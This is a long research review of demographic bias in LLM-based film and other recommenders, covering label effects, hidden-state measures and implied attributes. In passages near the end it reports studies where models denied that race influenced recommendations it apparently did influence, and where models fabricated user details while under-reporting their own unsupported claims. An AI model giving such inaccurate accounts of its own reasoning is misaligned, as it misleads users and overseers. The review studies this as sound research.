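After basic fine-tuning, only about three of the 4,995 lists had the right length. Restricting the titles did not fix this, but the new training did. The reason isn't obvious, since the change applied only inside titles and not to the decision to stop.

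The model could still name a film twice, and about one title in 12 was a repeat in the last version. If a label causes one extra repeat, the list has one fewer distinct film, which lowers the measured overlap even when predicted taste hasn't changed. Blocking titles the model has already used would be a simple fix.

### Comparing labels with paraphrases

For the last version in the table, the researchers trained the model on 37 wordings of the request, including some with misspellings. They then compared one reference wording with four others: a paraphrase, a change to the instructions, a change of format and a compact version. The average overlap was 0.749, up from 0.680 without the varied training.

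The next table compares that figure with the label results. The number of shared films assumes that no list contains repeats.

| Lists compared | Jaccard overlap | Films shared out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the neutral request | 0.749 | 8.6 |
| Neutral and gender label | 0.831 | 9.1 |
| Neutral and age label | 0.820 | 9.0 |
| Male label and female label | 0.811 | 9.0 |
| Younger label and older label | 0.841 | 9.1 |

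The gender and age labels replaced about one recommended film in ten, no more than rewording the request did. An experimenter who had only the label figures might have reported, correctly, that gender and age alter the recommendations, without knowing that a change of wording has at least as large an effect.

The comparison isn't exact, because the paraphrase figure comes from a different version of the model. For the wording test, the researchers moved articles to the front of titles (*The American President*), while for the label tests they kept the MovieLens form (*American President, The*). Keeping the MovieLens form raised the hit rate from 10.67 to 12.47 percent, possibly because it changes the tree. With articles in front, 18.4 percent of the catalogue begins with the same fragment, and the model has to choose that fragment before it can pick any of those films. With the original titles,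 no opening fragment covers more than 1.8 percent. The more accurate version might also be less sensitive to wording, which could be tested by running the same five wordings on it.

The paraphrases may also change too much of the text to be a fair baseline. A new format or a compact prompt probably changes more than a short phrase about gender does, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that larger edits have larger effects. On the other hand, the model's training included varied wordings but no demographic labels, which should have made the paraphrases less disruptive than the labels. A paraphrase that matched the label in length would be a better test.

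The last two rows of the table offer another check, which doesn't depend on the title format. The "younger" and "older" lists are more alike (0.841) than the neutral and labelled lists (0.820), so the presence of an age label seems to matter more than the age it states. A rewording effect would produce this pattern. With gender, the male and female lists are slightly less alike (0.811) than the neutral and labelled lists (0.831), so the content of a gender label probably has some influence.

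But even the two gender labels seem to cause many of the same changes. If each label independently replaced about 9 percent of the neutral films, the male and female lists would share about 8.2 films and have an overlap of about 0.70. The actual overlap is much higher. Both labels may be replacing films that barely made the neutral list, and a paraphrase might replace the same ones.

The researchers don't report genres for the labelled lists, so the lists could contain a small but consistent stereotype. They also don't report a hit rate for labelled prompts, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the changes helped. In other experiments, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports generally comparable accuracy with and without sensitive attributes in the prompt, except for one model on Last.fm.

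The small changes may also be specific to this kind of model. Fine-tuning on thousands of neutral requests probably made it rely on the history. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) found that models without such training can react much more strongly to a label.

### Balancing the training data and adding film knowledge

The Istanbul researchers also tested whether balancing the training data would make the recommender fairer. The original data had 20 training examples per user, and 72 percent of the users were men. For the gender-balanced version, they kept the total at 99,900 examples but gave each gender half. The 3,620 men contributed an average of 13.8 examples each, and the 1,375 women 36.3. For the age-balanced version, the 2,152 older users contributed an average of 23.2 each, and the 2,843 younger users 17.6.

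A third version kept the original examples and added 7,683 questions and answers about the films' genres and plots. The gaps in the table are absolute differences in HR@10 with neutral prompts. The standard errors are calculated from the group sizes and hit rates.

| Training data | HR@10 | Gender gap, points (standard error) | Age gap, points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.47% | 0.45 (1.05) | 0.69 (0.94) |
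| Gender-balanced | 11.32% | 1.21 (1.00) | not reported |
| Age-balanced | 12.39% | not reported | 0.38 (0.94) |
| Added film knowledge | 12.24% | 0.10 (1.04) | 0.32 (0.94) |

The gaps between groups are far too uncertain to support the researchers' conclusion that age balancing and added knowledge reduced them. The researchers also conclude that gender balancing lowered accuracy without reducing the gaps, and they suggest that the effect of balancing depends on the attribute, but there is a simpler explanation.

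### How uncertain the group gaps are

Each user is either a hit or a miss, so the uncertainty depends on the hit rate and the number of users in each group. If *p* is the overall hit rate, the standard error of the difference between men and women is approximately:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*ₘₑₙ + 1/*n*_women) )

For the original data, that gives:

√( 0.1247 × 0.8753 × (1/3,620 + 1/1,375) ) = 0.0105, or 1.05 percentage points

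The 95 percent interval, about two standard errors on either side, runs from −1.6 to 2.5 for the gap of 0.45 points and from −0.8 to 3.2 for the gap of 1.21 in the balanced version. Both intervals include zero. The smaller gap would have almost disappeared if about six more or six fewer of the 1,375 women, depending on which gender was ahead, had received a correct recommendation.

Chance alone also makes an absolute gap average more than zero, because differences in either direction count as positive. If the model were equally accurate for men and women, the measured gap in a sample of this size would still average about 0.84 points, which is larger than the original gap. A gap of at least 1.21 points would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time.

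The increase from 0.45 to 1.21 is no more convincing. If the two gaps were statistically independent, the standard error of the change would be √(1.05² + 1.00²), or 1.45 points, nearly twice the change of 0.76. The true standard error is probably lower, because the same users took both tests and many would be hits in both. But the change would be significant only if the hits and misses in the two versions fell on almost exactly the same users.

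The absolute gaps don't show which group was ahead. If women were ahead in one version and men in the other, the change would be 1.66 points rather than 0.76, which might be statistically significant if the two versions' hits overlapped a lot. The researchers could settle this by reporting each group's hit rates and the number of users whose results changed.

None of the age results is distinguishable from zero either. The fall from 0.69 points to 0.38 or 0.32 is about a third of one standard error.

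More users would help, but MovieLens-1M doesn't have enough. With the same proportions of men and women, a test would need about 30,000 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 1.21 points, and over 200,000 for a gap of 0.45. An easier improvement would be to hold out several films per user and score the share the model recommends, which gives more information about each person than a single hit or miss.

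Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none, so Wang and colleagues also tested for equivalence. They treated a change in accuracy of less than two percentage points as negligible and checked whether the 90 percent interval fell within that range. With six days of travel history, the label's effect passed, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.8 points. However, they chose the two-point limit after seeing the main results, which weakens the test. The original gender gap on MovieLens would narrowly fail the same test, with an interval from −1.3 to +2.2 points. Two points would also be a generous limit for MovieLens, where it is about a sixth of the hit rate.

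### Which of the other differences hold up

The overall fall in accuracy after gender balancing is better supported than any of the gaps. The hit rate fell by 1.15 points, or about 57 users. If hits in the two versions were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 points and the fall would be just short of significance. Because both tests used the same users, the true standard error is probably smaller.

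A fall in accuracy would make sense, because gender balancing replaced almost a third of the men's examples with more examples from the same women's histories, adding no new women or choices. Duplicating women's records did little for Melchiorre and colleagues' music recommenders for much the same reason. Age balancing changed the data far less, since older users already supplied 43 percent of the examples. This difference alone could explain why accuracy fell with gender balancing but not with age balancing. To compare the attributes fairly, the researchers would need to shift the same share of examples for each.

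One difference between men and women is clearly larger than chance would explain. With the original data, the SNSR for gender was 0.052, which here is the difference between the two groups' average overlap with their neutral lists. Overlap lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.83, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.38. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most 0.012, less than a quarter of the observed value. Adding the label replaced about 0.3 more films per list for one gender than for the other.

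A larger change in women's lists still doesn't show that the label "female" affects the model's predictions more than the label "male" does. The training data had fewer examples from women, so the model may be less certain about their histories, and any change to the prompt might alter their lists more. The researchers could check this by reporting the paraphrase test separately for men and women. If women's lists also changed more after a paraphrase, the difference would come from unstable predictions rather than the word "female".

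Balancing raised the SNSR for gender from 0.052 to 0.064, and added knowledge lowered it to 0.029. The decrease may be real, but neither change is significant under the worst-case standard error. The overlap between neutral and gender-labelled lists changed even less in practical terms, falling from 0.831 to 0.824 after gender balancing, or by about one film in every 23 lists.

All these calculations cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of users, not the uncertainty from training. The researchers trained each version just once. A second run with different random choices would use other examples and produce a somewhat different model, with different hit rates and gaps. Fixing the random choices makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much another run would differ.

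Training each version five times would address this. If the gender gap ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points among five models trained on the original data, a gap of 1.21 after balancing would not be evidence that balancing had an effect. If all five original models had gaps below 0.5 and all five models trained on balanced data had gaps above 1, balancing would be the likely cause of the difference, at least for these users.

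## Changes inside the model that the recommendations do not show

A model might recommend the same ten films to a man and a woman even though it processed the two gender labels very differently, and comparing the lists would not reveal this. Lu and colleagues therefore built FairGap, a benchmark released in August 2026 that measures changes both in the recommendations and inside the model. A language model represents each word or part of a word in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which each layer revises. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of commercial models, so the benchmark uses six open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

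FairGap covers films from MovieLens, books from Goodreads and games from Steam. Each prompt lists up to 20 items from the user's history, starting with the highest rated, adds a summary of the user's favourite genres, and asks for ten recommendations. The paired prompts differ in one sentence:

- "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man"
- "The user is a person in their 20s" or "The user is a person in their 50s"
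- "The user is a white individual" or "The user is a Black individual"

Every user gets both labels and there is no neutral prompt, so the results show how far apart the two lists are, but not which label moved the recommendations away from the model's default.

### Rank-biased overlap

Lu and colleagues compare the lists by rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010). It gives more weight to the top of a list and can compare lists that share only some of their items. The calculation finds the share of titles in common in the first place, then in the first two places, and so on down to the tenth:

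overlap = (1 − *p*) × Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) × *A*(*d*)

*A*(*d*) is the share of the first *d* titles that the two lists have in common. FairGap sets *p* to 0.9, so each depth counts nine tenths as much as the one before. The list change is one minus the overlap.

This formula can't be exactly what the researchers used. It stops at ten titles, so even identical lists would have an overlap of only 0.651 and a list change of 0.349, yet the paper reports averages as low as 0.074. As *Don't Measure Once* (2026) points out, a score cut off in this way is a lower bound. Lu and colleagues must have rescaled it to reach 1 or extrapolated it beyond the tenth title, as Webber and colleagues' method allows. The choice affects what a given score means:

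| Difference between two lists of ten | Jaccard overlap | List change, rescaled | List change, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tenth film | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Different first film | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Same films in reverse order | 1 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| No films in common | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A list change of 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that 36 percent of the films changed. Replacing the top film could be enough.

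### How much the film lists changed

These are the MovieLens results, averaged over the six models:

| Label | List change, average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.453 | 0.288 (Llama-8B) | 0.723 (Gemma-7B) |
| Age | 0.631 | 0.515 (Mistral-7B) | 0.805 (Qwen-7B) |
| Race | 0.707 | 0.412 (Qwen-32B) | 0.983 (Mistral-7B) |

Race labels were the most disruptive in only three of the six models for films and three of the six for books, although Lu and colleagues conclude that they are consistently the most disruptive for both. For games, race had the smallest average effect, at 0.406, compared with 0.676 for gender.

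FairGap can't show whether the changes made the recommendations less accurate. Its accuracy score, Match@10, measures how well the recommendations fit the genres in the user's history, and the prompt already states those genres. A model could score well by following them without predicting any film the user later chose. The user counts suggest that the film data come from MovieLens-1M, which records gender and age. A follow-up could therefore hold out real choices and test whether the model predicts them better when given the user's correct gender or age than when given the wrong one.

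The benchmark also has no repeated prompts or paraphrase baseline. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that these settings do not guarantee the same output on different hardware or with different batch sizes, so repeating some prompts would still have been worthwhile.

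Lu and colleagues varied the wording only to see whether the label effect persisted. For Llama-8B, the list change was 0.620 when the labels were "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", and 0.469 when they were "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old". The measured effect fell by about a quarter even though the two pairs of labels mean almost the same thing. The researchers could have used their existing outputs to get a paraphrase baseline, by comparing the list for "in their 20s" with the list for "a 25-year-old".

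*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B on user histories from MovieLens-1M and Last.fm-1K. Some prompts added a sentence stating the user's gender, age or both, while others paraphrased the instructions as a baseline. The demographic sentence changed the recommendations more on average than the paraphrases did. For all three models on both datasets, it also shifted the recommendations towards items that were more popular in the stated group than among users as a whole.

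This is good evidence that labels can have an effect beyond that of rewording the prompt, including in recent commercial models. But the paraphrases added no detail about the user, so adding an irrelevant detail, such as a house number, would be a stricter comparison.

### Why the changes are larger than in a fine-tuned recommender

FairGap's list changes look much larger than those in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*. In that paper, a fine-tuned model that could only recommend films from a catalogue produced "male" and "female" lists with about nine films in ten in common. Some of the difference comes from the measure, because two lists that share nine films can still have a list change of 0.36 or more if the top film differs or the order changes.

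Another likely reason is that FairGap's models were not fine-tuned on viewing histories. Free-form answers also leave more room for change, because a model without a catalogue can name any film. Differences in spelling may count as changes, since Lu and colleagues describe no step that matches titles to a catalogue.

A small difference early in the answer can change the rest of it. Suppose a model gives *Alien* a 31 percent chance of being the first title and *The Matrix* 30 percent. A slight change in the prompt could reverse their order, and the model would then choose the other nine films after a different first title. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) changed only the number format in which six small models ran, and between 49 and 100 percent of the outputs changed. Often a single different word fragment changed the rest of the answer. Their tests did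 not involve recommendations, but a list of ten titles is open to the same problem.

Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from free-form generation by running one of FairGap's models with and without a catalogue restriction and scoring both runs by Jaccard overlap.

### Measuring change in the hidden states

Lu and colleagues measure internal change by comparing the paired prompts' hidden states at the end of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer. They do this a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and at the last layer. They use cosine distance, which is 0 if two hidden states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

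The score combines the four distances, with more weight on depths where a simple classifier can better tell the labels apart. The weights seem to make little difference. For Mistral-7B with race labels, the reported score and the plain average are both 0.070. The last layer contributes three quarters of that total. At the end of the prompt, the last layer's hidden state directly determines only the first word fragment of the answer, so the score may contain little information about films further down the list.

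For each model, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between internal change and list change across users. The correlation would be 1 if users with larger internal changes always had larger list changes. On MovieLens, the average was 0.115 for gender, 0.123 for age and 0.224 for race. Even the correlation for race is weak, because one ranking would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The lowest and highest results for individual models, −0.154 and 0.370, both came from Dolphin-34B.

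The size of the change inside the model can differ greatly from the size of the change in its recommendations. Llama-8B gave one user entirely different lists under the two age labels, although the internal change was only 0.003. For another user, the internal change was eight times as large, but the lists were nearly the same, with a list change of 0.114.

Lu and colleagues take the weak correlation as evidence that tests of recommendations alone miss bias inside the model. It could also mean that the internal score is a poor measure of what matters for recommendations. The result depends heavily on where in the prompt they read the hidden states:

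| Hidden states used, Llama-8B on MovieLens | Internal change, gender | Correlation, gender | Correlation, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the label's words | 0.0398 | −0.244 | −0.104 |
| End of the prompt | 0.0070 | 0.064 | 0.289 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.00005 | 0.181 | 0.166 |

The size of a cosine distance is also hard to interpret, because in many models all hidden states point in roughly the same direction. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 (a distance of 0.01) between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B. By contrast, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a similarity of around 0.2 (a distance of around 0.8) between different prompts within a Llama model and within a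 Mistral model.

Differences in the usual distance between prompts inside each model could reverse a comparison between models. With gender labels, the internal change averages about 0.016 in Mistral-7B and 0.001 in Qwen-32B. If the usual distances measured in other tests apply here, the change is 2 percent of that distance in Mistral and about 10 percent in Qwen, so Qwen's relative change would be larger. This calculation is rough because the distances come from other tests and, for Qwen, a smaller model. FairGap could avoid the problem by dividing each internal change by the average distance between different users' prompts in the same model.

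Internal change can track changes in recommendations much more closely than FairGap found. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five models on film recommendations after conversations that hinted at a user's demographics. They first used causal tests to find the layers through which the hints affected the answer. They then correlated change in those layers with change in the recommended lists, which they measured by comparing plot summaries rather than titles. The correlation reached 0.87 in one case and was generally higher for hints that changed the recommendations more. Each test had only 50 conversations, and choosing the layers separately for each type of hint may have raised the correlations. Still, FairGap's weak correlations may reflect its choice of layers and measures more than a real separation between hidden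 states and recommendations.

### Sorting users into four groups

Lu and colleagues also sort users by whether the change in their recommendation list and the change inside the model are each large or small. They worry most about the group with a stable list but a large internal change, which they call "silent internal bias".

The classification separates cases that an average would combine. With race labels, for example, 90 percent of Mistral-7B's Goodreads users had high values on both measures, while 92 percent of Qwen-7B's Steam users had low values on both. But "high" is relative, because the method sets new cut-offs for each model, dataset and attribute. It classified 71 percent of Gemma-7B's Goodreads users as high on both measures, although the model's average internal change on that dataset was only 0.001.

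The method also rejects any cut-offs that leave a group empty, so it always finds some users with "silent" bias. As a check, the researchers tried simpler cut-offs for Llama-8B with gender labels on MovieLens. The table compares the results with what two unrelated measures would give.

| Group | Split at the medians | If unrelated | "High" means top quarter | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list changes | 24.5% | 25% | 18.4% | 18.75% |
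| Both change | 26.6% | 25% | 6.6% | 6.25% |
| Neither changes | 25.5% | 25% | 56.6% | 56.25% |
| Only the hidden state changes | 23.4% | 25% | 18.4% | 18.75% |

Finding users in the last group is not evidence of a distinct kind of bias, because slightly more users would fall into that group if the internal score were random numbers.

### Removing the gender direction

FairGap's most striking result comes from an intervention in the hidden states. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states for all the "woman" prompts and for all the "man" prompts, and took the difference as the gender direction. In the five layers where the averages differed most, they set the part of each hidden state along that direction to zero while the model read the prompt. They measured the effect in three cases:

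| Model and data | Internal change, before and after | List change, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 to 0.00014 | 0.359 to 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 to 0.00092 | 0.400 to 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 to 0.00194 | 0.381 to 0.588 |

Removing the gender direction from Qwen3-32B reduced internal change about eightfold but more than doubled list change. The fall is unsurprising, since the intervention removes the main difference that the internal score measures. The rise is harder to explain, but Lu and colleagues suggest that the gender direction is only one source of the difference between the lists, and that removing it makes the recommendations unstable.

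Damage to the model could explain the rise even if the model has no hidden gender bias. Suppose hidden states average 8 along the gender direction for "woman" prompts and 10 for "man" prompts. Setting both to 0 removes the difference of 2, but also a large shared component that the model may need. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this kind of intervention could leave some models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved both values to the midpoint, which would be 9 here. In their hiring tests, this kept differences in interview rates between groups below 2.5 percentage points and largely preserved the models' performance.

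*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that changing one by intervening in hidden states often changed others. But removing a direction does not necessarily make recommendations diverge. When Yan and colleagues removed the directions associated with demographic hints, the hints often had less influence on recommendations, although how well this worked varied by model and attribute.

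Lu and colleagues report no accuracy scores after the intervention, so their results can't show whether the recommendations still suited the users. It is also unclear which users the results cover. The film tests list 6,040 users, which is everyone in MovieLens-1M, but the benchmark kept only 5,950 of them, and the researchers say they tested on held-out users.

Two controls would help explain the rise in list change. The first applies the same intervention to prompts with no demographic label. If those lists also changed a great deal, the intervention would be disrupting recommendations in general. The second removes a random direction that accounts for as much of the hidden state as the gender direction does. If the "woman" and "man" lists then diverged just as much, the rise would have nothing to do with gender.

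## Attributes the user implies but does not state

A chat model can respond to a user's gender, age or race even if the prompt doesn't state them. A user who signs a request for film recommendations as "Emily" has given the model an implied attribute, meaning a characteristic it could infer without being told. In *IP-Dialog*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) say the model first infers the attributes that matter to the request and then uses them to shape its answer.

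Testers need to measure what a model infers about a user separately from how it uses the inference, because comparing answers alone can't separate the two. Suppose "Emily" and "Jack" get the same ten films. The model may not have connected the names with gender, or it may have done so and treated gender as irrelevant to the request. In the second case, the inference could still affect the next request. If the lists differ, the names may have suggested different genders, but they may also have suggested different ages or nationalities.

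### The cues and what else they reveal

Most of the cues that researchers use contain more than the attribute under test:

| Cue | Example | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Emily" | age, ethnic background |
| Pronoun | "films suitable for her" | little |
| Dialect | grammar typical of a region or group | home region, formality |
| Something the user mentions | a charity, a food, a hobby | real interests, location |
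| Earlier conversation | a saved discussion of abortion law | opinions |
| Films or songs already chosen | ten films from the user's history | the taste the model has to predict |

Earlier conversations can affect requests made in a new session. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory feature or custom instructions to give it the views of two invented Americans on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions about other subjects in fresh sessions. ChatGPT used "economy" and "local" more often for the Republican-leaning persona, and "democracy" and "global" more often for the Democratic-leaning one. The study is small and qualitative, but it gives testers a practical reason to use accounts with no saved memory, because stored information about the user may otherwise affect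 the answer to a prompt that looks neutral.

### Stated and implied race

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of stated and implied identity. The researchers sent seven chat models about 120,000 requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others used grammar associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans, mentioned something associated with one of these groups, or stated the race outright ("keep in mind, I am Black"). They then used government statistics to find what share of the students or residents in each recommended place belonged to the user's group.

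Stating a race raised this share strongly for every group except white users. Mentioning an organisation or activity associated with a race raised it less, but consistently. Dialect had little effect, but the test mostly varied grammar, so slang or spelling might matter more.

The associated items are an imperfect test of race. The researchers asked the models themselves to list things linked with each group, which favours cues the models will react to. One item is volunteering with an organisation that serves Black communities in major cities. A person of any race who mentions this may well want to live or study near such a community.

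The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users, with requests that gave no sign of race for comparison.

| Model | No sign of race | Model denied an influence | Model admitted an influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 15.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
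| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

Models' responses usually cited race as an influence when a Black or Hispanic user had stated their race, but did so at most 7.7 percent of the time when the user had only implied it. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models obscure the role of race.

Some of the denials must have been wrong, but the averages don't show how many. If every affected GPT-4o list had a Black share of 35.6 percent and every unaffected list had 12.5 percent, only about 15 percent of the lists in the "denied" column would need to be affected to produce its average of 15.9 percent, and the other denials could be correct. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the average was 11.2 percent both when the model denied an influence and when the request gave no sign of race.

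### Measuring the inference directly

Asking a model what it has inferred may not work either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) compared three small open models' answers about a user with what their hidden states contained. The study used 14,000 conversations built from templates. In each one, a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically linked to a group (miso soup for Asian users, for example, or beer for men).

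To read the hidden states, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's internal numbers. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect introductions that state an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") and introductions that don't.
2. After each one, insert "I think the age of this user is", record the hidden state, and train the probe to predict the stated group or "no information".
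3. Insert the same sentence at later points in the test conversations and see what the probe predicts.

The training introductions mention no foods or hobbies, so the probe can't have learned the stereotypes from its training data. If it predicts "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the association probably comes from the language model.

In Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8 percent of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4 percent of those with neutral topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. But when the user asked directly about their own demographics, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2 percent of the time, so a tester who relied on that question would have concluded that the models had inferred almost nothing.

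The inserted sentence prompts a guess, and the probe is less reliable in long conversations than in the short introductions it was trained on. Even in conversations on neutral topics, its age predictions for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". The difference between the results for stereotyped and neutral conversations is therefore more informative than either result alone.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether models use implied attributes by asking indirect questions, including a request for books or films that represent "people from my background". They counted which groups the answers named but did not measure whether the recommendations suited the user. After stereotypically Asian topics came up, Llama answered a request for a story about "my culture" with Korean street food and K-pop. Stereotypes significantly affected such answers only for some groups and models.

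Stating an attribute did not always override the stereotype. When users stated one gender but discussed topics linked with another, the probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of Llama's conversations. In its indirect answers, Gemma also named the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often. If a label in a film request has a weak effect, the model may therefore have relied on cues elsewhere in the prompt instead.

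The researchers could correct this by pushing the models' hidden states towards the group the user stated. But when the user had not stated a group, pushing the hidden states towards "no information" generally made the models name the stereotyped group more often in answers to indirect questions.

### Scoring inference and response separately

Peng and colleagues score the two steps in 1,000 synthetic dialogues that cover recommendations, predictions of behaviour and advice. In each dialogue, the user hints at some of 12 kinds of attribute, including age, profession, health and interests. The model must work out which of these matter to the question, infer their values, and answer.

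Suppose the relevant attributes are age and hobby, and the user is a child who likes music. A model that picks age and income scores 0.5 for relevance, because it found one of the two relevant attributes and one of its two picks is relevant. If it correctly infers that the user is a child, it scores 1 for values, because that score covers only the relevant attributes it picked. A separate score compares its final answer with a reference answer.

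Across six models, relevance and value scores had a correlation of 0.957, so models that did well on one part of inference tended to do well on the other. The evidence that better inference leads to better answers is weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1-mini ranked in that order for both relevance and answers, with average answer scores of 49.9, 49.6 and 46.5 out of 100. Llama 3.1 70B averaged only 36.1, but it often produced invalid or meaningless responses, so its low score may have little to do with personalisation. Rescoring the answers using only dialogues in which the model inferred the attributes correctly would help test the link.

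A bigger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the reference answers by reasoning from the attributes to what such a person would want. One question, for example, is which car would suit the user's lifestyle. No real person chose a car, so a model scores well by making the same assumptions as GPT-4o. This may also be why GPT-4o and Claude outscored human annotators. IP-Dialog can test whether a model picks up hints and applies them as expected, but the expected answers may be based on stereotypes.

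### Whether instructions to be fair help

If a model uses an implied attribute against the user's wishes, the simplest remedy is to tell it not to. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* tested this on job and news recommendations, with 300 real users' histories for each. The neutral prompt referred to "this user", and the others replaced those words with "him", "her" or "them", or with a role such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The pronouns only imply an attribute, but "senior citizen" nearly states an age, and being a college student is directly relevant to a job search.

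The researchers tried three instructions. The first called the model an "unbiased" recommender, the second asked it to reflect on possible biases, and the third named the attribute it should not be biased about. These are the SNSR values for gender in job recommendations, measured by Jaccard overlap:

| Instruction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
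| "Unbiased" role | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Reflect on biases | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| Avoid gender bias | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.080 |

Seven of the nine results are worse than with no instruction, but for age, eight of nine are better. The largest improvement, from 0.504 to 0.139, came when the researchers asked Llama to reflect on biases.

The instruction that brought that improvement may also have made Llama less accurate on neutral job prompts. The paper's results table shows its accuracy score there falling from 0.419 to 0.341 with the instruction, but the written discussion attributes Llama's weakest job results to the "unbiased" role. If the discussion is right and the table's columns are mislabelled, the score fell only to 0.404.

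An instruction that names the attribute could also make a model give it more weight. In a study of news recommendations, adding an instruction to avoid gender bias to prompts with "her" led the models to recommend more news about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. A film recommender might react the same way, but the study didn't test films or music.

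### Invented facts about the user

A model may also infer far more than the cues support. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and one or two hobbies. The models then carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 resulting claims about these people into four classes:

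- **Grounded:** the claim restates a fact.
- **Reasonable:** it follows from a fact by one step of common sense.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on what people in that group or job are supposed to be like.
- **Fabricated:** it has no basis in the facts.

Fabricated claims and stereotypes together made up 35 to 49 percent of claims, depending on the model. A human who labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's decisions agreed with the judge 95 percent of the time on whether a claim belonged to one of these two classes. On average, 31 percent of claims were fabricated and 10.5 percent were stereotypes, so most unsupported claims did not come from group averages.

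The tasks explain part of this. Three facts about someone's job and hobbies are not enough to describe their apartment, and 58 percent of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27 percent for birthday gifts, a task closer to film recommendation. When the researchers instead asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences incorrect. The models could infer cautiously when asked to, but were less cautious when writing for the user.

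The models' own reports of unsupported claims were also inaccurate here. Qwen3-8B classed 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49 percent of them that way, the highest share for any model. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (rank correlation −0.60), although the 95 percent interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06.

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot with two invented users, in which models updated a saved profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. One still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described their first trip to a big city for fun. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier attributes, which inflated the totals. But a recommender that uses such a profile would treat an old guess as part of the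 user's history.

### Serving the user or imposing an average

Using an implied attribute can help people whose tastes differ from the model's default. In Kantharuban and colleagues' experiment, white users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while users from other groups had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations matched to their group. A model that ignored every hint would give those users recommendations better suited to someone else. A user who mentions a Nigerian church choir may be pleased to see Nigerian films without asking for them.

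A model that infers a user's group may get the group wrong, or get it right and still predict the wrong taste. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that people of any race may enjoy Japanese films. The model may also represent the group too narrowly. When users stated that they were Black, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to just 7.8 percent of the Black population of the three cities. A model could similarly recommend the same few expected films to a varied audience.

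The user's own choices and ratings can show which is happening. A tester could take real users' histories, add a first name typical of each user's gender, and check whether the held-out films appear more or less often. The results should be separate for people whose tastes are close to their group's average and people whose tastes are far from it, as in this invented example:

| Women in the test | Number | Hits without a name | Hits with a female name |
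|---|---|---|---|
| Taste close to the women's average | 600 | 180 | 216 |
| Taste far from the average | 400 | 120 | 84 |
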